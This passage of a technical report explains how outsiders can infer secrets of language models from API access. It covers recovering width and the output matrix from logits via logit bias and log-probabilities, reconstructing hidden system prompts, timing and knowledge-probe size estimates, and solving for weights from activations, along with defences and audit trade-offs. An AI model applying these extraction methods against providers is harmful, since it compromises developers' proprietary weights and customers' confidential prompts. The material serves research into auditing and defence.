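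Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values in descending order and look for the largest ratio between consecutive values. They demonstrate this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 prompts added a substantial singular value, while later prompts added only tiny ones. The method works with the logits for any subset of tokens larger than the hidden dimension.

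Adding random noise to the logits does not easily hide a model's width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested a toy model with a width of 64 and still found the right width when the noise was about as large as the logits. The recovered matrix was more sensitive, and its error grew in proportion to the noise.

To recover the matrix itself, an attacker could start with the first two columns of the table, which equal W multiplied by a square matrix G. The columns of G are the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the row for "Paris" in WG is (5, 4) instead of (2, 1). Carlini and colleagues get a more precise result by using the directions from the singular value decomposition instead of raw columns, but they also end up with W multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

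Outputs alone can't reveal G completely, because a model that used WG and adjusted its hidden states to match would return the same logits. The attacker can still learn some facts about the tokens, such as which rows are sums of other rows. The row for "Paris" is the sum of the rows for "Lyon" and "a" in W, and also in the attacker's version, where (3, 3) + (2, 1) = (5, 4). But the attacker can't recover the angles between rows. The rows for "the" and "a" are at right angles in W but only 37 degrees apart in the attacker's version.

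### Collecting full logits through an API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let users add up to 100 to the scores of as many as 300 tokens. An attacker could combine the two features to recover the scores of all the other tokens.

Suppose that an API returns only the top two log-probabilities, and an attacker wants the logit of "the" for the first prompt in the table. Normally "the" is the least likely of the five tokens and doesn't appear. The attacker adds a bias of 10, which raises its logit from 1 to 11. The API now returns −0.004 for "the" and −6.004 for "Paris". The difference is 6, and after subtracting the bias the attacker knows that the logit of "the" is 4 below that of "Paris". In general, if y is the log-probability that the API returns,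 B is the bias and R is a reference token without a bias, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

An attacker who gets five log-probabilities per query can compare four tokens with the reference at once, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) worked out much the same attack in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and used the bottleneck to reduce the number of API calls it needs. Once an attacker has as many independent logit vectors as the hidden dimension, every later vector is a combination of those, so the attacker needs to measure only enough of the new vector's entries to find the combination, as with the Paris and Lyon rows above. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this would cut the calls per vector from 20,000 to about 800.

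Finlayson and colleagues had to deal with an API that gave different responses to identical queries, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. To tell which copy had produced each response, they used the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens. This gap stays the same when a bias is added only to other tokens.

Attackers could recover logits without log-probabilities if the API still let them set logit bias. They would raise a token's bias until the model output that token, and the bias required would show how far its logit had been below the highest one. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google have since changed the features these methods relied on.

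### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

They first tried the attack on six open models, whose weights they could check.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

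The error is the typical difference (root mean square) between an entry of the recovered matrix and the true one. A randomly initialised matrix would have given an error of about 0.02. To calculate the error, Carlini and colleagues needed W itself to find the matrix that best converts their version into W. A real attacker would have the same information, but in unknown coordinates.

For GPT-2 Small, the attack recovered a width of 757, which is 11 below the true width of 768. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden states for 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions. At higher numerical precision, the hidden states used all 768 directions, but around a dozen had singular values far below the rest. The attack therefore measures how many directions a model effectively uses, which in the other five models was almost exactly the width.

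Logits can also reveal a smaller design choice, the type of normalisation a model uses. Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the output matrix, rescaling it to a standard length. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, while another, RMSNorm, does not. The subtraction removes one direction of variation, so after some adjustment of the data the attacker measures a width one less than the true width. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage models and concluded that both used LayerNorm.

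Their tests on commercial models covered five that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
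| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last three matrices, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data from the attack afterwards. The prices were low for an attack that took so many queries, up to 20 million for ada's matrix, but each query was only a few tokens long.

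The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (0.4 per cent). The share is higher in smaller models, at about 1.9 per cent for LLaMA 7B. A competitor might not need to recover the unknown matrix G, which has 67 million entries in the larger model, because it could train its own layers underneath the stolen matrix to produce hidden states in the attacker's coordinates. It would still have to train the other 99.6 per cent of the model. Finlayson and colleagues argue that learning the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

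An auditor with full logits could do all this much faster than a customer. Customers needed thousands of queries to assemble one logit vector, whereas the auditor would receive one with every token the model generated. For the largest LLaMA model, a little over 8,192 tokens could be enough, or about seventeen answers of 500 tokens, as long as the texts were varied. A developer that hands over full logits should assume that it is also revealing the model's width and its output matrix up to G. A query limit low enough to prevent this would be too low for most audits.

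### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, based on nearly 6,000 outputs they collected in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, so the researchers concluded that the width was at most about 4,650, and guessed 4,096.

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" gives two reasons for estimating gpt-3.5-turbo's width as 4,096 rather than about 4,600. The first is that errors in the collected data can only make a model look wider, so 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. The second is that developers tend to choose powers of two, such as 4,096. This second reason is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two versions of LLaMA have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two.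 A width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fall inside the measured range without any corrupted data.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are around that size. This is even more speculative. If the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, its total size could have been much larger. A competitor can therefore use the width to estimate a model's size, but the estimate can be wrong by a large factor.

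### Signatures that show when a model has changed

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the bottleneck to check on providers. They call the set of logit vectors a model can produce the model's image. Two models with different output matrices have different images, so the image can identify a model.

In the example, "Paris" minus "Rome" always equals "a" minus "the". Both differences are 1 for the first prompt, −1 for the second and −3 for the third. The rule also works for log-probabilities, because a constant added to every score cancels out. If the developer fine-tunes the model and the row for "Rome" changes from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the logit of "Rome" for the first prompt rises from 4 to 5. "Paris" minus "Rome" is then 0 while "a" minus "the" is still 1, so the outsider can tell that the output matrix has changed. A real model has thousands of such rules.

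Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70m, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted only that copy's image, and not even those of the copies saved just before and after it. The outsider doesn't need to know the prompt to run this test.

A customer who repeats the measurement over time can learn about updates that the provider hasn't announced. If the logits change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the layers below the output matrix. If the image changes as well, the provider may have fine-tuned the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues thought customers might also be able to recognise LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes a restricted change to the weights, but they left the algorithm to later work. The same test can expose a company that sells access to someone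 else's open model in breach of its licence, although the company could evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Later researchers looked for model changes using much less data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examines the top few log-probabilities of a single output token on one short, fixed prompt. The idea is that most modifications affect all of a model's weights, so nearly any output should change slightly. Log-probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, so the test has to separate real updates from this noise. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for an ordinary user of a black-box API. These tests need less data than recovering an image but reveal less about which part of the model has changed.

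Anyone who has measured a model's image can also forge its signature by making up log-probabilities that lie within that image. The signature is therefore poor evidence in a dispute over whether a model produced a certain output.

### The ellipse

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a second regularity that is much harder to copy. It comes from normalisation, which the worked example left out. If the model rescales every hidden state to the same length, all hidden states lie on a sphere, or on a circle when the hidden dimension is two. The output matrix stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, or the circle into an ellipse.

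Take two tokens whose rows in W are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and hidden states of length 1. Their logits always satisfy

(z₁ / 2)² + z₂² = 1

which is an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. Someone who sees enough points can fit the ellipse and learn the 2 and the 1.

For a full model, the fitted ellipse shows how the last layer stretches and rotates the sphere, and any constant it adds (the bias values). These parameters remove about half of the uncertainty in G. The attacker then knows W up to a rotation of the hidden state, which gives the true lengths of the token rows and the angles between them. Khilar explains that nobody can use logits to determine W any more precisely, because every logit would stay the same if a developer rotated every hidden state and turned the output matrix to compensate.

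An attacker needs about d logit vectors to find the image of a model of width d, but about d(d + 3)/2 to find the ellipse, because its equation has that many unknown coefficients. For a width of 4,096, that means about 8.4 million vectors instead of 4,096. Each vector takes on the order of d queries when an API reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time. The prompts also have to get longer as d grows, because there aren't enough distinct short ones. The total number of prompt tokens therefore grows as d³ log d.

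Using OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would be more than $16 million.

The attacker then has to fit the ellipse, which takes time proportional to d⁶, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width makes the fitting take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. From timings at widths of up to 256, they extrapolated that fitting the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They warn that the extrapolation is only a rough guide, and they can't rule out a faster way of forging points on the ellipse.

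For a model with a width of 8,192, an auditor with full logits would need the logits from about 34 million tokens, or 67,000 answers of 500 tokens. That is a large number of answers, but an automated evaluation could collect them, so the cost of queries wouldn't protect the developer. The only remaining obstacle would be the time needed for fitting.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipse as a secret key because it is hard to copy and easy to check. A provider would give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could later confirm whether the provider's model had produced a disputed set of log-probabilities. The third party would learn the shape of the last layer but nothing about the layers underneath. In tests on four families of open models, outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other. The third party would need to see log-probabilities,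 however, and by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, for a handful of models.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Logits reveal information about the text a model is processing as well as about its weights. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used log-probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts. An attacker might, for example, want the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each user's message.

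The new method first compresses the log-probabilities. In the table's first prompt, the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "the" is 4, and the log-probability of "a" minus that of "the" is 1. These two differences contain the same information as the two-number hidden state, in different coordinates. For a real model with a width of D, about D + 1 log-probabilities are enough. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the new method needs roughly 4,600 log-probabilities, while the earlier one needed all 100,277 in the vocabulary.

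Nazir and colleagues trained a second language model on 2 million prompts to guess a prompt from the compressed output probabilities for a series of generated tokens. They measured how often it guessed the prompt exactly.

| Hidden prompts given to Llama 2 Chat | Best earlier log-probability method | Method using only the answer's text | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23% | 21% | 51% |
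| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | 7% | 1% | 13% |

Log-probabilities let an attacker learn a good deal more than text alone did, but how much more depended on the model and the prompts. For Llama 3 Instruct, the rates were 33, 22 and 5 per cent. The best of several simple requests to repeat the prompt recovered 62 per cent of the code prompts from the base version of Llama 2, which hasn't been trained to act as a chatbot. That was more than the new method recovered.

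For audits, the result means that log-probabilities can be confidential even when the model's width is not. If a developer gave an auditor the logits from real conversations but withheld the text to protect its customers, the auditor might be able to reconstruct some of that text. Test prompts the auditor wrote would not create this problem, unless the developer had added secret instructions.

### Why the attacks stop at the last layer

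All these methods work because the last step before the softmax is multiplication by a single matrix. An attacker who has recovered that matrix also knows the final hidden states, in unknown coordinates. But those states come from a nonlinear layer whose inputs the attacker hasn't seen. By April 2026 researchers had hardly got any further. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026), a lecture from that month, gives only the last layer and the ellipse as examples of actual parameters recovered from logits.

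Older attacks recover deeper layers of small networks by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues explain that these attacks don't work on commercial language models, partly because customers can send only whole tokens and so can't make tiny changes. The models are also far larger, contain attention and normalisation steps that the older attacks can't handle, and return numbers of limited precision.

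Khilar's more fundamental explanation is that logits don't contain enough information to determine the deeper weights. In a toy model with a width of 64, the inputs to one layer varied in only eight directions. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of the layer's matrices without affecting any output. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out made no difference either, so the outputs didn't even reveal the layer's size.

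This gives developers limited reassurance, because a thief doesn't need weights that never affect an output. Khilar doesn't show that finding an equivalent network is hard, and leaves open whether this can be proved for realistic models. In practice, developers are protected because nobody has a fast method for finding such a network from tokens and logits.

Logits also reveal some structure beyond the last layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that tables of logits for many prompts and possible continuations have approximately low rank. Combining a model's outputs for unrelated prompts can even generate a response to a new one. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops a theory of how someone could learn a model with this property from queries. Both papers concern copying a model's behavior, which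 an attacker can attempt without knowing any of its inner weights. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* presents NightVision, which estimates a model's number of layers and parameters, also without recovering weights.

An attacker seems to need much more access to recover a full layer. In the most recent such attack, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete layer, including its attention and feed-forward steps, up to symmetries. The largest layer they recovered had about 1 million parameters and a width of 256. The attacker knew the architecture, could feed in any list of numbers in place of a token's embedding, and saw the layer's full output vector for the last token. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent, even when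 the layer ran in BF16, a low-precision number format.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a method by Lin and colleagues for attacking several layers at once. It has so far worked only on small synthetic models, and it needs the final vector for every token at very high precision. API customers cannot send or read vectors. An auditor who could do both at a chosen layer would meet two of the main conditions for Zheng and colleagues' own attack, but the layer would be hundreds of times larger than any they tested.

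## What can still be inferred after providers restricted their APIs

The 2024 attacks needed full logits, which customers could piece together from log-probabilities and logit bias. Providers have since changed those features, but customers can still roughly estimate a model's width, depth and size. Estimating the width takes hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Defences and what they cost users

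Carlini and colleagues listed several ways to block or slow their attack. The simplest is to remove logit bias, so that customers can't raise an unlikely token's score to make it appear in the API's results. But software developers use logit bias to control what a model writes, and researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning. A provider could preserve some of these uses by letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores.

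A milder option is to refuse any request that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities. The attack then costs about ten times as much, and customers who need only one of the two are unaffected. OpenAI similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt.

Providers could also add random noise to the logits. Khilar's toy model suggests that hiding the width would take a lot of noise, which may make their models less useful.

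Rate limits would work by keeping the number of logits an attacker can learn for any one prompt below the model's hidden dimension. If each query reveals five logits, a cap of 1,000 queries per prompt would reveal at most 5,000, which is too few to find a hidden dimension of 8,192. The provider can't base the cap on the model's hidden dimension, because the cap would reveal it. The provider would also have to track every customer's queries and pool the records to catch attackers with several accounts, which would put customers' privacy at risk.

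The last two defences change the model. A provider can disguise the model's width by adding columns to the output matrix and filling the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 this way. If the extra columns are small enough, users barely notice. The provider could also put a nonlinear step between two final layers, which would remove the pattern the attack relies on. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer alone would need more than 10 billion weights.

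A provider can also stop returning log-probabilities, but then customers can't use them to judge how confident a model is. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted them to check classification labels and found that the API returned none when the answer had to follow a fixed format. Customers also lose the most sensitive way to detect that a provider has changed a model.

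### What customers could get in late 2026

OpenAI still documents both features. According to its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, customers can shift a token's score by up to 100 in either direction and request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens, compared with the five available to Carlini and colleagues. If the sampled token is outside the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999 instead of its log-probability.

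Support for log-probabilities varies by model, though, and the most capable models return none. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI's reference page includes a sample request for log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol.

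OpenAI may not have made this change to protect its models. A contributor to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* points out that none of the company's reasoning models has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, but can't tell whether this was deliberate or a side effect of the design.

It is less clear what other companies offer. Ellis and colleagues say that most providers still return one log-probability per token. This conflicts with Finlayson and colleagues' account, which implies that Anthropic and Google return none. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, forum user Jiri_Podivin reported that Google rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that was an older model, and the request went through an interface that imitates OpenAI's.

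The logit bias setting may matter more than the log-probabilities, because an attacker can recover logits with that setting alone. OpenAI's reference page doesn't list the models that accept it, so it is hard to tell how many the attack could still work on.

### Estimating width from one log-probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for an API with no logit bias that returns only the log-probability of the token the software drew. The first stage estimates the hidden dimension in four steps:

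1. Find prompts that could continue in almost any way. NightVision tries strings of five random characters, drawn from sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. It then changes the best strings one character at a time to make the next token even less predictable, and keeps 20,000 prompts.
2. Draw a next token for each prompt up to a million times, at temperature 2. With one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68 per cent of the probability at normal temperature and 14 per cent at temperature 2. With a more predictable prompt, they still had 34 per cent at temperature 2.
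3. Build a table of prompts and tokens, which will have gaps wherever a token never came up. Repeatedly delete the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps until none remain. The remaining tokens are the common set.
4. Estimate the rank of the completed table, which reveals the width for the same reason as in the 2024 attacks.

The five-token example from the previous section shows why an incomplete vocabulary is enough. Suppose the model never draws "a" for the third prompt, where its logit is lowest. NightVision deletes "a" and keeps the other four tokens. After the attacker removes the unknown constant from each column, the third column is still twice the second minus the first, so the hidden dimension must be two.

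NightVision needs so many draws because, for a real model, the common set has to contain more tokens than the hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues prove that if every token were equally likely, about V × ln(D + 1) draws per prompt would be enough, where V is the vocabulary size and D is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, that is 990,000 draws per prompt, or about 20 billion in total.

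The fourth step is also harder than it was in 2024, when the singular values of nearly complete logits dropped sharply at the true width. The singular values of NightVision's table decline smoothly, partly because models calculate with only about three significant digits. The program therefore looks for the sharpest bend within a likely range and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the range was 3,585 to 4,730.

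Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models that they ran themselves, with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. The worst errors, between 49 and 64 per cent, were on some dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). With too few draws, the method tends to underestimate the width. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, even the largest number of draws gave a range of 1,655 to 3,077.

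The average error was 9 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this design makes the pattern emerge sooner. But none of the mixture-of-experts models they tested was wider than 2,048, and narrow models need fewer draws anyway, so the figure is weak evidence that the method would work as well on a large commercial mixture-of-experts model. None of the models they tested, mixture-of-experts or not, was wider than 4,096.

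### What the tokens would cost

Ellis and colleagues found that inferring the width of a model with billions of parameters takes more than 200 billion tokens, with a median of about 400 billion. These counts are 12 to 190 times what the 2024 attack would need to find the same width through an API with logit bias.

Each draw uses about 40 tokens, nearly all of them input, so 200 billion tokens are enough for 5 billion draws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's price, and APIYI, which resells access to OpenAI's models, lists prices for two cheaper ones. OpenAI also lets customers request up to 128 answers to one prompt. If it charges for the prompt only once, the bill falls by more than 80 per cent.

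| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost at one draw per request | Cost at 128 draws per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $45,000 | $6,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $450,000 | $63,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2.2 million | $265,000 |

The median budget would double these amounts, and OpenAI's discount for slower batch processing would halve them. A serious competitor could afford any of them but would have more trouble going unnoticed. At 1,000 requests a second, 5 billion single draws would take 58 days, and every prompt would be a meaningless string of symbols.

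The prices only show the scale of the attack, because NightVision wouldn't work on OpenAI's API as the company documents it. Astra returns no log-probabilities, and the models that do return them give real values for only 20 tokens per prompt, while NightVision needs thousands. Ellis and colleagues conclude that current APIs don't fully hide a model's architecture, but for width they have shown this only with an API that returns the true value for every token drawn.

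### What response times reveal

NightVision's second stage needs no log-probabilities. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of its answer, and when the prompt is very long, most of that work consists of comparing tokens with one another. Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt in tokens and d the hidden dimension. They find the constants α and β by timing open models whose dimensions they know. Suppose that one of these models has 32 layers and takes 2 seconds longer than the fixed delay α. If a target of the same width takes 3 seconds longer, it has about 48 layers.

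The time depends on depth multiplied by width, so an error in one causes an error in the other. If the estimated width is 20 per cent too low, the estimated depth will be 25 per cent too high.

To get the parameter count P, they assume that the target has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, unless they know better. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives roughly

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives 8.03 billion, which is the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

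For models with more than 3 billion parameters, NightVision's estimates of depth and size were off by about 53 per cent on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width. For smaller models the error was often more than 100 per cent. When they used NightVision's own width estimates on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40 per cent for width, 25 per cent for depth and 65 per cent for size.

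This stage needs only 10 million tokens, which cost about $100 at Astra's input price. But Ellis and colleagues timed single requests on GPUs they controlled. Commercial services handle many customers at once, and OpenAI sells faster and slower processing of the same model, so a customer would have to work out how much of the delay comes from the model itself. Calibration helped keep the error at around 50 per cent when they moved between two types of Nvidia GPU, but they haven't tested the timing estimates on commercial mixture-of-experts services.

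A provider can't easily hide how long its answers take. Random delays would slow every customer down, and an attacker could average them out by repeating the request. OpenAI pads the messages it sends while generating an answer, which hides the length of each piece of text from someone watching the network but doesn't hide the response time from the customer.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

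A customer can also estimate a model's size from its answers alone. As Li (2026) observes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, so it has to store the fact in its weights. Earlier research estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. Storing one of 500 possible years takes about 9 bits, so a model that knows many such facts must have many weights.

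Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for founding years, while others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. After removing ambiguous questions, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. An outsider can therefore estimate a closed model's size by asking it the same questions and comparing its score with this trend.

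Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and 72 per cent were within a factor of 2. A range that is right 90 per cent of the time has to extend a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimates are sensitive to small differences in score, since 5 points correspond to a doubling in size.

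Ordinary benchmarks work less well for this purpose because small models keep getting better at them. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on Li's questions barely changed.

Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and the upper end of the fitted line is based on only two open models with more than a trillion parameters. Training that changes how readily a model answers can also distort the estimates. Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. For mixture-of-experts models, the score tracks the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token.

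Customers can also compare models' wrong answers for signs of shared weights. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that they share weights. Between successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate was below 10 per cent, about what Li would expect from separately trained models. These comparisons rest on a few dozen questions at most, but they show that customers can learn something about how a developer produces its models as well as how large they are.

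Restricting log-probabilities does not stop this method. At Astra's prices, asking 1,400 questions would cost less than $10 if each question and each answer took 100 tokens. A developer could make its model refuse obscure questions, but that would make the model less useful to customers.

### What full logits would add for an auditor

| Property | Customer | Auditor with full logits |
|---|---|---|
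| Width | Off by 23% on average in tests, for 200 billion tokens or more, if the API returns every drawn token's log-probability | Usually exact or off by one, from slightly more tokens than the width |
| Output matrix | Not recovered by these methods | Recovered up to a change of coordinates |
| Depth | Off by 25 to 53% on average in tests on larger models | Much the same as for a customer |
| Number of parameters | Usually within a factor of about 3 | Much the same as for a customer |

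For a model with a width of 4,096, NightVision's median token budget is about 100 million times what an auditor with full logits would need. The restrictions have therefore made full logits more sensitive than in early 2024, when customers could still find an exact width cheaply.

How much this matters depends on how useful an exact width is to someone who already has a rough estimate. If a customer estimates 8,192 and could be off by up to 23 per cent, the true width lies between about 6,700 and 10,600, a range that contains only four multiples of 1,024. A competitor choosing a width for its own model would gain little from knowing which of the four was right. The output matrix is a clearer gain, since no customer can get it from a single log-probability per token, but it is only one layer of the model.

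Logits add much less to what outsiders can learn about a model's total size. Any customer can already use Li's questions to estimate a size band like those developers offered European officials instead of an exact parameter count. An auditor might get better timing data than a customer if the developer set aside a server for the audit, because no other traffic would disturb the measurements.

A developer can also give an auditor some logits without revealing the model's width. If it always returns the logits for the same 1,000 tokens, the table of results has only 1,000 rows, so its rank can't exceed 1,000 however many prompts the auditor tries. These logits would be enough for a test that compares the scores of "yes" and "no", but not for one that needs the whole distribution. The developer would have to keep the list of tokens fixed, because an auditor who could choose new ones for each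 request could eventually collect the logits for the whole vocabulary.

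## Whether reading activations gives away the weights

Someone who records a weight matrix's inputs and outputs can calculate the matrix. They need recordings from about as many tokens as the matrix has input dimensions, which is fewer than 30,000 even for a large model. But engineers more often record the hidden state after each layer, and calculating weights from hidden states is much harder because several nonlinear steps lie between one and the next.

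### Solving for a matrix

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices that perform a simple multiplication, y = Wx. Here x is a list of activations, W is the matrix and y is the list that comes out. Suppose W has two rows, (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and an observer who doesn't know them records two tokens:

| Token | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 5) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (7, 0) |

If the first row is (a, b), then a + 2b = 4 and 3a + b = 7, so a = 2 and b = 1. If the second row is (c, d), then c + 2d = 5 and 3c + d = 0, so c = −1 and d = 3. The observer now has the whole matrix.

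Each token provides one equation per row, and each row has as many unknowns as x has entries. The number of tokens needed therefore equals the length of x, however many rows the matrix has. The inputs also have to be linearly independent. A second token with x = (2, 4) would have been useless, because its output would have been twice the first token's.

With more tokens than the minimum, the observer can use least squares, which finds the matrix that makes the total squared error as small as possible. If the columns of X are the recorded inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs, the answer is

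W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

The extra tokens help because models round their numbers. Suppose rounding changes the first row's outputs from 4 and 7 to 4.1 and 6.9. The two tokens then give (1.94, 1.08) instead of (2, 1). Adding a third token, with input (2, −1) and an output of 3.1 instead of 3, brings the least-squares answer back to exactly (2, 1) because the errors happen to cancel. Usually they cancel only in part, and halving the remaining error takes about four times as much data.

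Rounding does much more harm when the inputs are almost the same. Suppose the observer records the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the first row's exact outputs are 3 and 3.01. If the software rounds both outputs to 3.0, the observer calculates the row as (3, 0) instead of (2, 1). An error of 0.01 in one output becomes an error of 1 in each weight. The wrong row still gives nearly correct outputs for inputs close to (1, 1), but for (1, −1) it gives 3 instead of 1.

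An observer can't learn how a matrix treats directions that its inputs never take, and real activations can leave some directions unused. Carlini and colleagues found that the final hidden states of GPT-2 Small effectively used only 757 of their 768 directions. This gap would rarely affect the outputs of a copied model, because its activations would rarely take the missing directions either.

### How much data a large model takes

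Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's open models, has 80 layers, each with seven large matrices. An observer would need this many tokens to solve for them:

| Matrix | Inputs × outputs | Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67 million | 8,192 |
| Attention: key and value (each) | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8 million | 8,192 |
| Attention: output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67 million | 8,192 |
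| Feed-forward: the two entry matrices (each) | 8,192 × 28,672 | 235 million | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward: exit matrix | 28,672 × 8,192 | 235 million | 28,672 |

Every token passes through all 80 layers, so the same 28,672 tokens, or about 57 answers of 500 tokens, would be enough for the whole model. Calculating each of the largest matrices takes tens of trillions of operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

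The recording would be large. For one of the feed-forward entry matrices, the inputs and outputs for 8,192 tokens come to 8,192 × (8,192 + 28,672) numbers, or about 302 million. The outputs make up 235 million of these, one for each weight. For all the weight matrices in the 80 layers, the outputs would total about 68 billion numbers, or 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone stealing a model this way has to copy out at least as many numbers as the model has weights, so a cap on outgoing data would stop them.

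A mixture-of-experts model takes more tokens because each token goes through only some of the matrices. If each token used 8 of 256 experts, and all experts were used equally often, the observer would need 32 times as many tokens to collect the same number of recordings for each expert.

### A private layer on a public model

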